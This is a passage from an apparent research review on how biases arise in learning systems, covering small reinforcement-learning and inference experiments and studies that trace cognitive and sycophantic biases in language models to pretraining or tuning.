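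The proofs show that reasonable-looking rules can produce these errors, and in some cases must. The size of the errors depends on details that vary between systems. In Denrell's example, the learner cuts back on sampling if its first average falls below zero. If it cuts back only when that average falls below −1, the bias shrinks from −0.141 to −0.052, and with a cut-off at −2 it nearly vanishes. Making every sample ten times larger, so that the learner starts with 20 tries instead of 2, reduces the bias to −0.045. The hot stove effect is therefore a concern mainly for learners that cut back after a few bad trials.

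Real systems also violate the theorems' simplifying assumptions. The theorems treat each option separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for many options, so evidence about a popular option may correct the estimate of a neglected one or transfer an error to it. Developers may add exploration for other reasons. Options may improve after the learner has stopped choosing them, which makes its old estimates less accurate than the formulas imply. A Bayesian's remaining pessimism is mild, but a language model choosing between suppliers or job applicants may not weigh its small samples as a Bayesian would.

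Of the effects described here, overestimation in Q-learning has the firmest link between theory and a working system, because the Atari experiments measured its size and how much it hurt performance in 49 games. There is no comparable measurement for trapped priors. The dog example proves that a small bookkeeping error is enough to create one, but finding out how often deployed systems make that error would require examining their design and logs.

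## Experiments on small learners trained from scratch

A proof covers only learners that meet its assumptions, and neural networks often don't, so the alternative is to train some and observe the results. Small networks make it practical to run the cause test properly, on copies of one learner whose histories differ in a single respect. Researchers know every example each copy was trained on, and they can restart training from random weights. Like the learners in the proofs, these networks haven't been trained on human text, so they can't have copied errors from it.

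### A network that learns how to weigh evidence

In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) proposed that people learn a shortcut from the problems they usually meet, rather than working through Bayes' theorem afresh each time, and that the shortcut goes wrong on other kinds of problem. They trained small networks on a laboratory psychology task to test whether this would produce base-rate neglect and conservatism. Dasgupta (2019) describes the simulations in detail in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*.

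The task involves two urns, one with mostly red balls and the other with mostly blue. The experimenter picks an urn with a known probability and draws some balls from it, and the subject judges which urn they came from. The network took as input the prior probabilities, the proportions of colours in the urns and the balls drawn, and it output the probability that the balls came from the mostly red urn. It had a single hidden layer of only two units, which limits how complicated a rule it can learn.

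Training brought the network's answers as close as possible to the correct posteriors, averaged over all the problems it met. The measure of distance was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the network's probabilities Q with the correct probabilities P:

sum over the hypotheses of Q × log(Q / P)

This is zero when the two match. The training used problems from 15 published experiments on people, plus some random problems, but not the answers people had given.

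The two-unit network underweighted both the prior and the evidence, so it showed base-rate neglect and conservatism together, as Benjamin found in people. It gave the evidence even less weight when the sample of balls was larger or the urns were easier to tell apart, which also matches the human data. The network had too few units to distinguish all the problems, so it gave similar answers to many of them. Its answer hardly changed once the correct log odds went beyond about 5 in either direction (a probability above 99.3% or below 0.7%). A network with eight hidden units gave almost exactly the right answers and showed little base-rate neglect.

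Dasgupta then kept the two-unit network but changed the training problems. In 90% of the new problems, the draw contained nearly equal numbers of red and blue balls and so gave almost no information about the urn. On the same test problems as before, this network's log odds stayed roughly between −1 and 1, or between 27% and 73% as probabilities, however strong the evidence. Only the training problems differed, so this result passes the cause test.

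A more extreme case shows why the mix of problems matters. Suppose that in some cases the evidence is useless and the correct answer is 50%, while in the rest it is strong and the correct answer is 90%. Imagine a learner so limited that it must give the same answer every time. The answer with the smallest average divergence is the one whose log odds equal the average of the correct log odds:

| Share of training cases with useless evidence | Best single answer | Correct answer when the evidence is strong |
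| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 87.8% | 90% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 90% |
| 90% | 55.5% | 90% |

All three learners do as well as they can on their own training cases. The third does badly only if it is used where strong evidence is common. The two-unit network is less restricted but has the same trade-off, and its bias harms its performance most on problems that differ from those in training.

People seem to adapt in a similar way. Dasgupta and colleagues report an experiment in which the mix of problems determined whether people under-reacted to the prior or to the evidence. According to the summary in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022), people who repeatedly saw strong evidence and uninformative base rates learned to ignore base rates, then made errors on problems where base rates mattered.

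The match between the network and people does not prove that they err for the same reason. *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (2015) shows that disturbing the weights of a network that stores the prior can also produce base-rate neglect, with no change in the training problems. The disturbance makes the stored probabilities more equal, and a learner that treats all hypotheses as equally likely beforehand ignores the base rate. Neural networks do not have to make such errors. In *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback* (2017), Orhan and Ma trained ordinary networks that came close to optimal inference in nine perceptual tasks.

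### Agents that never get past their first experiences

Dasgupta's networks had no influence over which problems they were given, but in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from reward, the learner's actions determine what data it collects. The learner usually stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Early experience is sampled more often because it has been in the buffer longer. If a learner draws evenly from everything stored so far, then after a million steps it will have trained on the thousandth step about ten times as often as on the 500,000th.

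In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) investigated whether this advantage does lasting damage. They named the effect after the human tendency to give first impressions too much weight. Mila's blog post about the work, also titled *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic example, in which people thought better of "Steve" when a list of his traits began with "smart" and "diligent" than when the same list began with "jealous".

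In the first experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to run. Its learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), normally updates its networks once per step. Nikishin and colleagues had one learner collect 100 steps of experience, update 100,000 times on those steps alone, and then train as normal. It still had not recovered after almost a million more steps. Nobody would train a robot this way in practice, but a learner that made nine updates per step throughout, which is much closer to normal use, failed in a similar way.

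The failing learner might have collected poor data, as in the hot stove effect. To check this, the team started an identical learner from random weights and gave it the failing learner's records. The new learner's performance quickly rose to near the best possible, so the records contained enough information to learn the task, but the original learner could not use it. The comparison also provides a standard for judging the original learner without any Bayesian calculation, because it shows what the same algorithm can learn from the same evidence when it lacks the earlier history.

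The remedy follows from this result. At intervals, the team replaced the weights in the last layers of the network with random ones and kept the replay buffer. SAC's networks are small, so they reset them completely every 200,000 steps. They also tried resets with two other algorithms, SPR, which played 26 Atari games, and DrQ, which controlled simulated bodies from camera images. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, with the best settings found for each method:

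| Algorithm and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPR, Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated bodies, from internal state | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated bodies, from images | 569 | 762 |

The gains from resets are between 26% and 34%. The 95% intervals with and without resets overlap somewhat for SAC but not for the other two algorithms. Resets helped more when the learner updated more often per step, which is expected if the problem is too much training on early data. With 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's score. On a simulated cheetah-running task, SAC did well without resets, and adding them brought no real benefit. Emptying the replay buffer as well did serious harm, so the learner has to keep its stored experience while discarding what it learned from it.

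In one of the failures, DrQ made no progress on a balancing task with rare rewards, even though it reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts. It failed to learn from this useful evidence, and more exploration would not obviously have helped, since the rewarding experience was already in its buffer. With resets, it learned to perform almost perfectly.

These experiments are strong evidence about what causes the effect, how long it lasts and how much it harms performance. They are weaker evidence that the learner weighs evidence wrongly, as opposed to having lost much of its ability to learn anything. Nikishin and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks trained on their own value estimates gradually become less able to represent new functions, and they suspect that this makes the effect of early data worse. Heavy training on 100 steps might do similar damage whatever those steps contained.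 Training a new learner just as heavily on 100 steps recorded by a skilled one would test this. If the new learner still failed, the repetition would be the cause, and "primacy bias" would be a misleading name. If it did well, the content of the early experience would matter, which is much closer to what psychologists mean by the term.

### A large reward that outweighs a better total

People tend to remember an experience by its most intense moment and its end, and give too little weight to the rest. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (Veselý, Todorov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bias in a small network that learns from reward.

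The effect depends on a method for giving earlier situations credit for later rewards. As in Q-learning, the learner compares its estimate for the situation it just left with the reward it received plus its discounted estimate for the new situation. The difference is the error. In the simplest method, the learner corrects only that last situation, so the effect of a reward spreads back one situation at a time. Eligibility traces speed this up. The learner keeps a fading record of the situations it has passed through, and each new error corrects all of them in proportion to what remains of the record:

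change in weights = learning rate × error × trace

A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how slowly the record fades. At 0, the learner corrects its estimate for only the latest situation, and at 1 it corrects its estimates for every situation along the route.

Veselý and colleagues gave their network a choice between two doors, each leading to a ten-step path. The steady path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The peaked path gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the tenth and nothing at the others. With future rewards discounted by 5% per step, the steady path is worth 16.05 and the peaked path 12.81. The network had 16 hidden units and trained for 1,000 episodes with stochastic gradient descent, which multiplies every error by the same fixed step size. It rated the peaked path higher than the steady one for values of λ between about 0.15 and 0.50.

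They attribute this to the size of the updates. With a fixed step size, an error of 10 moves the weights five times as far as an error of 2. Because all the estimates share the same weights, one large shift can disturb many estimates at once. They tried RMSprop, an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size during training by dividing each weight's update by the typical size of its recent updates. This reduces unusually large updates. With RMSprop, the network ranked the paths correctly.

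The results may have a simpler explanation, because the network hardly trains on later steps when λ is small. It was trained on a sum of squared errors instead of with the trace rule above. In this sum, the first step counts in full, the second is multiplied by λ, the third by λ², and so on. The paper treats the two methods as equivalent, but in general they aren't. When λ is 0, the trace rule still learns from every step, while the sum includes only the first. At λ = 0.3, the third step has a weight of 0.09 and the tenth a weight of 0.00002.

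That alone could reverse the ranking. A learner that had learned only the first three rewards on each path would value the peaked path at 9.0 and the steady one at 5.7, and the two values would not be equal until it had learned the first five. The error would also appear mainly at middling values of λ, because at very low values the learner would miss even the third reward, and at high values it would include the later ones. RMSprop might correct this problem too, since it enlarges updates that are usually tiny. However, the paper reports that the network overestimated the peaked path, and missing later rewards would tend to make both estimates too low, so large updates may play some part. Moving the reward of 10 from the third step to the eighth would help distinguish the explanations, because a learner that neglects late steps should then undervalue the peaked path.

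If the effect holds up, it is better described as built in than acquired. The pattern of rewards determines which path the network overrates, but the error comes from the training method, and changing the optimiser removes it even when the experience stays the same. Overestimation in Q-learning likewise comes from the training method. The experiment also provides little evidence about the "end" half of the human rule, because the final reward never varied. Veselý and colleagues conclude that rational value estimation requires adaptive optimisation, which is a very broad claim to base on one task with two paths. They also don't state how many times they repeated the training, so it is unclear how regularly the effect occurs.

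### When favouring confirming outcomes earns more reward

A biased belief can lead to better decisions. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning*, simulated a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options, each of which pays 1 or 0 with its own probability. After every choice, the learner sees what both options paid, so it cannot fall into the hot stove effect. It then adjusts each estimate:

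new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The biased learner uses a higher learning rate for outcomes that support its choice than for outcomes that count against it, while an unbiased learner uses the same rate for both. The rule comes from research on people by Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*.

| | Outcome better than expected | Outcome worse than expected |
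| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen option | Higher rate | Lower rate |
| Other option | Lower rate | Higher rate |

Suppose one option gives a reward 65% of the time and the other 35%, and the two learning rates are 0.35 and 0.15. If the learner always chooses the option with the higher estimate, its estimated odds of reward for that option settle at the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the learning rates, here 2.33. Its estimated odds for the other option settle at the true odds divided by that ratio. Once the learner has identified the better option, it therefore estimates the two reward probabilities at about 81% and 19%. Both estimates are wrong, but they are further apart than the true values.

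The wider gap protects the learner from noise in its choices. A common model of noisy choice, called softmax, gives the probability of picking option 1 as

1 / (1 + exp(−(estimate 1 − estimate 2) / T))

where T, the temperature, sets the amount of noise. At a temperature of 0.2, a learner with accurate estimates, 0.3 apart, picks the better option 82% of the time. The noise shrinks the biased learner's gap slightly, to about 0.6, but it still picks the better option 95% of the time.

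Lefebvre and colleagues simulated 45 pairs of payoff probabilities and compared the biased learner with one that takes a plain average of all past outcomes. Without noise, the averaging learner earned 0.2% more. With noise, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the biased learner earned 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% more, though they tuned its two rates separately for each noise level, which favours it a little. The biased learner also had an advantage when the payoffs changed during the task. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* reports a benefit for groups of learners too.

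Too much bias traps the learner in a false belief. If it happens to favour the poorer option early on, it takes that option's successes and the better option's failures more seriously, and so keeps finding support for its mistake. Without noise, this false belief becomes self-sustaining when the ratio of the two rates exceeds

√(odds of the better option / odds of the poorer option)

For options that give a reward 65% and 35% of the time, the limit is 1.86. It rises to 9 for rates of 90% and 10%, and falls to 1.22 for 55% and 45%. A learner is therefore most easily trapped when its options have similar reward rates, though it loses less reward by choosing the worse one. Noise raises the limit because it makes the learner choose the other option more often. Even above the limit, a run of unusual outcomes can free the learner, as happened around the 500th round of one simulation.

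This is a clear case of a trapped prior in a working learner, and the formula gives the amount of bias at which the trapping starts.

The asymmetry can also hurt when the learner sees only the outcome of the option it chose. Learning faster from good outcomes raises the estimates of both options. Suppose the learning rate is three times as high for good outcomes as for bad ones. If the two options give good outcomes 10% and 30% of the time, the estimates settle at 25% and 56%, which widens the gap from 20 points to 31. If they give good outcomes 70% and 90% of the time, the estimates settle at 87.5% and 96.4%, and the gap shrinks to 9 points because no estimate can exceed 100%. When good outcomes are common, learning faster from bad outcomes works better.

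These results show that a bias need not be harmful, but they are a poor argument for building the bias into machines. Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased learner could do equally well if its choices were less noisy. People may be unable to remove that noise, but a programmer usually can, by having the program always pick the option with the higher estimate. Because the program sees both outcomes, it doesn't need random choices to explore. And if anyone uses the estimates for another purpose, such as deciding how much to pay for an option, the distortion does harm even if the choices are good. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* notes that asymmetric updating produces over-optimistic expectations of reward.

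The simulations don't show a learner acquiring this bias, because Lefebvre and colleagues set the two rates themselves. A learner might acquire such rates if training adjusted them to increase reward across many noisy tasks. *Meta-learned models of cognition* discusses networks trained in roughly this way, whose assumptions about new tasks come from earlier ones. Such a network could learn an asymmetry that is useful when choices are noisy and keep it in tasks where they are not.

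### Why results from small learners may not carry over

The effect of size is the hardest to predict. Going from two hidden units to eight almost eliminated the errors of Dasgupta's network, but that result may not carry over to large models, because the eight-unit network had a single narrow task, while a language model has to handle an enormous variety of problems with one set of weights. The errors depend on capacity relative to the variety and difficulty of the problems, and nobody knows how to quantify that ratio for a large model. A better test would be to train networks of increasing size on an increasingly varied mix of problems and see whether the bias shrinks, grows or stays the same.

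Large models also train under different conditions. Primacy bias appeared in learners trained many times on a small early set of data, whereas language model pretraining usually uses most of the text only once or a few times. Nikishin and colleagues expect early examples to do much less damage when the learner doesn't collect its own data, because its mistakes then can't degrade later examples. Reward training is closer to the conditions in their experiments, since the model learns from its own attempts, but many of the methods used with language models discard old attempts quickly. The peak result seems even less likely to apply to large models in its present form, because developers normally train them with adaptive optimisers.

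A small experiment also has one clear standard, such as a correct posterior or a total reward. Unlike language model training, training a network towards correct posteriors does not reward it for copying human mistakes, so the network's behaviour does not show how strongly copying would reinforce or hide a bias of the kind Dasgupta found.

The experimental designs carry over to large models better than the sizes of the effects do. Researchers can change the mix of training problems and keep everything else fixed, as Dasgupta did, though with a large model they can usually do this only in the later stages of training. A company that keeps retraining a system on its own records could use the other design, training a fresh copy on the same records. If the fresh copy does well where the old system fails, the fault is in what the old system's weights have retained. If both make the same mistake,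 the company should examine the records or the learning rule.

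## Training experiments on language models: which stage the biases come from

Language models are trained in stages, so researchers can look for the origin of a bias by testing a model before and after a particular stage. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) did this for instruction tuning in *Instructed to Bias*, testing for three biases that psychologists had already measured in people.

People tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. When both chances are multiplied by four, to 80% and 100%, people tend to switch to the certain $3,000. This switch is called the certainty effect. It is inconsistent whatever a person's taste for risk, because multiplying both chances by the same number shouldn't change which gamble is better. In the decoy effect, buyers choosing between two products are drawn towards one of them when a third is added that resembles it but is plainly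 worse. Belief bias means judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is. "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" has a true conclusion but invalid reasoning, which is easier to see when made-up words replace "diamonds" and "gems".

Each bias score is the share of cases in which the model picks a target answer to a version of a problem designed to trigger the bias (the treatment), minus the share in which it picks that answer to a neutral version (the control). A model that picks the target in 90% of treatment cases and 70% of control cases scores 0.20. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's bias is in the same direction as people's. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, the treatment uses arguments whose believability matches their validity, and the control uses arguments made of invented words.

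| Bias | GPT-3, before and after tuning | T5, before and after | Mistral, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty | 0.00, 0.67 | 0.09, 0.17 | 0.03, 0.29 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.00, 0.21 | −0.03, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.26 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.04, 0.65 | 0.03, 0.39 | 0.05, 0.31 |
| Decoy near the dearer product | −0.15, −0.02 | 0.02, −0.18 | 0.03, 0.24 |
| Decoy near the cheaper product | −0.17, 0.08 | −0.15, 0.20 | −0.05, −0.03 |

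Every certainty and belief score rose, although the rise in T5's certainty score wasn't statistically significant. The decoy results are mixed. Flan-T5, the tuned T5, picked the more expensive product nearly every time even without a decoy, so its decoy score could hardly rise. The score fell because the model sometimes switched to the decoy, which cost even more.

The T5 and Mistral comparisons are easier to interpret than the GPT-3 one, because OpenAI didn't publish everything it changed between GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, the tuned version in the table. Text-davinci-003 also had preference training, and an intermediate version without it scored 0.24 for certainty.

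### What a low score means in a base model

A base model, which has had only pretraining, may score near zero because it is unbiased or because it isn't really answering the question. In the decoy problems, GPT-3 almost always chose whichever option came last. The team used every order of the options, so a model that always chose the last one would pick the target in half of the two-option problems and a third of the three-option ones, for a score of −0.17. GPT-3's scores were −0.15 and −0.17. Similarly, a model that calls every argument valid gets a belief score of exactly 0, because the content never affects its answer.

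Tuning may therefore reveal a tendency that the base model had but couldn't express. To help the base models with the format, the team showed them a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one. The base Mistral model's certainty score then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low. Mistral therefore seems to have had this one bias before tuning, but the other results don't show whether tuning created the biases or revealed them.

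Tuning doesn't always strengthen biases either. Hagendorff and colleagues had earlier found that intuitive errors in older GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, a finding that *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites alongside these results. Even in *Instructed to Bias*, belief bias grew as the GPT models became more accurate at logic, but GPT-4, which was right 84% of the time, showed less of it than earlier tuned models.

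### Exchanging the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues designed their later study, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, to test whether biases follow the base model or the instruction data. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because tuning had affected the two in opposite ways. On valid arguments, it had raised T5's belief score from −0.03 to 0.50 and lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. The negative score means tuned OLMo did worse on valid arguments that were believable than on those made of invented words.

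The two models had also learned from different instruction datasets. T5's was Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks, each with a single question and answer. OLMo's was Tulu-2, which consists of conversations between users and an assistant. The team trained each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, then tested the twelve resulting models for 32 biases.

Thirty of the tests use management scenarios from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, in which the model answers on a numerical scale. The score is again treatment minus control, but divided by the larger of the two answers:

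score = (treatment answer − control answer) / larger answer

The sign is reversed for biases that lower people's answers. A model that allocates 40% of a budget with no anchor and 60% after seeing a high anchor scores 0.33. Because of the division, the same 20-point shift scores 0.67 when it goes from 10% to 30% but only 0.20 when it goes from 80% to 100%. Two base models can therefore get different bias scores just because one normally gives higher answers.

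Some scores varied widely with the seed. For status-quo bias, the three copies of OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Averaging over seeds made the scores more stable, but the averages correlated only moderately with the scores of the original tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

To compare whole patterns of bias, the team treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured whether the points grouped by base model or by instruction data. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model, it takes the average distance a to the other models in its group and the average distance b to the models in the other group:

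silhouette = (b − a) / larger of a and b

The average over all the models is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

| Models and scores compared | Grouped by base model | Grouped by instruction data | Grouped at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo and T5, one score per bias | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| OLMo and T5, one score per scenario | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
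| Llama 2 and Mistral, one score per scenario | 0.096 | 0.014 | −0.001 |

The last row shows a replication with six models that other developers had trained from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Grouping by base model worked better in every comparison, so Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining.

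### How well the exchange supports that conclusion

The base model predicts the pattern of biases better than the instruction data do, but neither predicts it well. With one score per bias, the patterns of models with different bases were on average 12% further apart than those of models with the same base. For instruction data, the difference was 4%. With one score per scenario, grouping by instruction data also did better than chance.

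The published scores for individual biases are more informative than the clusters. For two of the 32 biases, belief bias on valid arguments and the framing effect (in which the answer depends on how the options are described), the six copies of OLMo all scored higher or all scored lower than the six copies of T5, whichever instructions they were trained on. For one bias, loss aversion, all six copies trained on Tulu-2 scored higher than all six trained on Flan, whichever base model they started from. For a given bias, a split this clean would happen by chance only about once in 460 times. So at least one bias appears to follow the instruction data, but most of the 32 don't consistently follow either the instruction data or the base model.

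The amount of tuning also matters. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments and 0.44 for framing. Itzhak and colleagues tuned the same base model on the same instruction collection, but their copies averaged only 0.10 and 0.11. To save computing time, they used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This lighter training recovered more than 85% of the original's improvement on a test of general knowledge, but only about a quarter of the rise in belief bias. It also makes the experiment more likely to attribute biases to pretraining, because a lightly tuned model stays closer to its base.

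The replication avoids this problem, because the other developers tuned all the weights. It also partly answers the objection that OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, since Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B are about the same size and have similar designs. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three. Even a perfect grouping would come up in about a tenth of random shuffles, so it would have been very unlikely to pass the 5% significance test the team used for the main experiment.

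The phrase "planted in pretraining" could mean several things, and the evidence for each differs. It could mean that the base model already shows the bias. The scores of −0.03 and 0.04 before tuning are evidence against this, unless the tests missed a tendency that the models couldn't yet express. It could also mean that the base model determines which way tuning will shift the bias. The belief scores support this, because both instruction datasets lowered OLMo's score and slightly raised T5's. The strongest claim is that something in the pretraining text caused the bias. The exchange can't establish this, because the two base models differ in more than their pretraining text.

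### Looking for the bias inside base models

Itzhak and colleagues suppose, based on the models' answers, that pretraining leaves a "latent bias" that tuning then brings out. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues looked for something similar in the internal activity of base models and found little of it (*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, 2026).

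The team studied biases triggered by misleading cues. The prompt for a multiple-choice question might include a user's remark that the answer is C, a worked example with a wrong answer, or a fake earlier reply in which the model had already chosen C. A model "flips" if it answers correctly without the cue but gives the cue's answer with it. The team tested seven kinds of cue on five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using identical prompts for the base and tuned versions.

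| Model family | Flips, base model | Flips, tuned model (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 5,580 | 3,680 |

These figures are raw counts, so a base model that answers fewer questions correctly without the cue has fewer chances to flip. That can hardly explain a difference as large as 11 against 5,950.

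A base model might still contain the tendency without acting on it. To check, the team gave the base models the prompts on which the tuned versions had either flipped or held firm, and tested whether the base models' internal activity differed between the two sets. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, adding the cue improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.09 in the four families other than Qwen. In the tuned models, a similar measurement was 0.20 to 0.31 above chance. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the later stages of training largely shape these biases, nearly the opposite of what the exchange experiment suggested.

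Qwen may help explain how both could be partly right. Its developers used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model may have learned from tuned models during pretraining. Gupta and colleagues mention this possibility but couldn't test it. If it is correct, the stage at which a bias appears depends on what text the developers used at that stage, and conclusions about pretraining drawn from older models may not hold for newer ones whose pretraining data contain more chatbot-written text.

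The two studies also measured different biases. Following a hint is a bias towards something in the prompt, and a model that has learned to give weight to what its user says may be more prone to it. Preference training may add to this by rewarding agreement. Belief bias depends on knowledge of the world, most of which a model learns in pretraining. Biases need not all come from the same stage.

### Whether the models are copying people

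If pretraining text causes some biases, the simplest explanation is that people are biased and models copy what people write. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy human choices, including choices that reveal no preference.

The researchers invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with an exchange rate of one to one. In one study, they told the models that people chose 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, which implies a preference for Tenits. In another, they said that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which people would do even if they liked both currencies equally. Half of the prompts swapped the two names. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability and a guaranteed sum in one of the currencies. They favoured guaranteed sums in the currency that people had chosen, and the effect was about as strong when the human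 choices implied no preference as when they implied one. In every GPT-4o answer that the researchers reviewed, the model inferred that people preferred that currency.

The prompt encouraged this mistake, because the list of choices came after a statement that people "tend to treat them differently". A human reader might also have concluded that people preferred one of them. The models were less likely to copy a preference when doing so meant accepting a lower expected payoff. In the study with a real preference, that preference swayed the choice in 37.5% of runs when the certain sum equalled the lottery's value, but in only 17% when the sum was half as much.

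The models also took on loss aversion from scientific papers that describe it as a bias. With no paper in the prompt, GPT-4o's choices implied that a loss counted 1.09 times as much as an equal gain. The figure was 1.52 after the full text of a meta-analysis reporting strong loss aversion, and 1.08 after one reporting almost none. Qwen read only the abstracts, and its figure rose only from 1.05 to 1.17. Here too, the instruction to use only the supplied text could explain much of the effect. When the researchers repeated their study with invented human gamblers and had GPT-4o answer all the gambles together, the copying appeared only where gains and losses were equal, so it did not lower the expected winnings.

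All of this copying happened within a prompt, so it doesn't show that training on human choices would have the same effect. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, where they changed the training text.

In one study, researchers had models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" and counted how often the results were positive or negative. They then trained small models further on posts by US Republicans and Democrats on Twitter. Before this training, the odds of a negative sentence were 1.8 times as high for "They are" as for "We are". Afterwards, they were 6.5 times as high. The researchers also trained the smallest GPT-2 model on the posts after removing half or all of the positive "we" sentences, the negative "they" sentences, or both. Removing half made little difference. Removing all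 of both kinds brought the model's bias down to about its level before the training, or below.

This is good evidence of copying, because the models started out the same and learned from closely related texts. But Hu and colleagues measured hostility towards other groups, which isn't an error in weighing evidence, and they tested for it with the same kind of sentence they had removed from the training text. Base-rate neglect would be a harder case, because a model would have to generalise from people's faulty reasoning about, say, medical tests and crimes to a new problem about payments.

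Simply copying the people in the training data also doesn't explain biases that run opposite to human ones. OLMo scored −0.32 for belief bias on valid arguments, and its copies trained on Tulu-2 averaged −0.55 for the endowment effect, in which people overvalue things because they own them. Such scores may come from the way the tests are built, or the models may have learned biases of their own.

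### Training models to update correctly

Researchers can also train a model to update its beliefs correctly and see how much its behaviour changes. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this with a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. The user's tastes stay the same, so each choice is evidence about what the user will want next.

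There are only 624 possible sets of tastes, so a simple program can apply Bayes' theorem exactly. It starts by treating them all as equally likely, then rules out or downgrades those that don't fit the user's choices. The program's accuracy was 58% after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing. People given the same task went from 39% to 47%.

The language models started much worse than the program, and the smaller ones hardly improved between the first round and the last. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help, nor did extending the task to 30 rounds. Models with pretraining alone did no better, so instruction tuning can't have created the problem.

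The team then trained three of the models in two ways. One set of copies learned from an assistant that always recommended the right flight. The other learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The figures are accuracies after one round and after five:

| Model | No extra training | Trained on right answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
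| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

The models learned more from wrong guesses than from right answers because the right answer in an early round depends on tastes that nobody could yet have worked out, so it looks partly random to the learner. The program's guess depends only on the evidence so far, which makes it a better guide to how to use that evidence.

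The improvement carried over to tasks the models hadn't trained on. After Bayesian teaching on flights, Gemma's final accuracy rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% at recommending products in a simulated online shop. The shop result is more impressive because the product descriptions are far less tidy than a list of four numbers.

Better answers might still come from a shortcut that happens to resemble Bayesian updating. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the trained models for this, mainly Gemma. It used linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to estimate each model's beliefs about the user's tastes. The estimated beliefs were closer to the correct ones in the copy trained on the program's guesses than in the copy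 trained on right answers. Reordering the evidence made no significant difference to either copy's accuracy, as Bayes' theorem requires.

The copies also differed in how they used their beliefs. The copy trained on right answers held more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. When Tsvilodub and colleagues transplanted beliefs into it from the Bayesian-taught copy, its recommendations agreed with the Bayesian program more often than before, but still less often than the Bayesian-taught copy's did. Bayesian teaching therefore seems to improve both the beliefs a model forms from the evidence and how it uses them.

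These experiments pass the cause test for updating habits. The copies started with the same weights and had the same task and training method. They differed only in the answers they learned from, and they ended up using evidence differently. The experiments also show that the poor updating could be fixed, at least in models of this size, which are well behind current models.

The experiments provide less evidence about where the poor updating came from, since training can fix a fault that it didn't cause. The original models may also have been generally unable to do the task rather than biased. One result does suggest a bias. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated users with real people, the original models did well after a single round, probably because most people have predictable tastes, such as wanting cheaper flights. But the models still didn't improve as they received more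 information about each person. That is how a model would behave if it had a sensible prior but gave the evidence almost no weight.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies ran the ideal version of the cause test, which is to pretrain matched models on texts that differ only in the suspected cause. Hu and colleagues say that training such models from scratch takes a prohibitive amount of computation.

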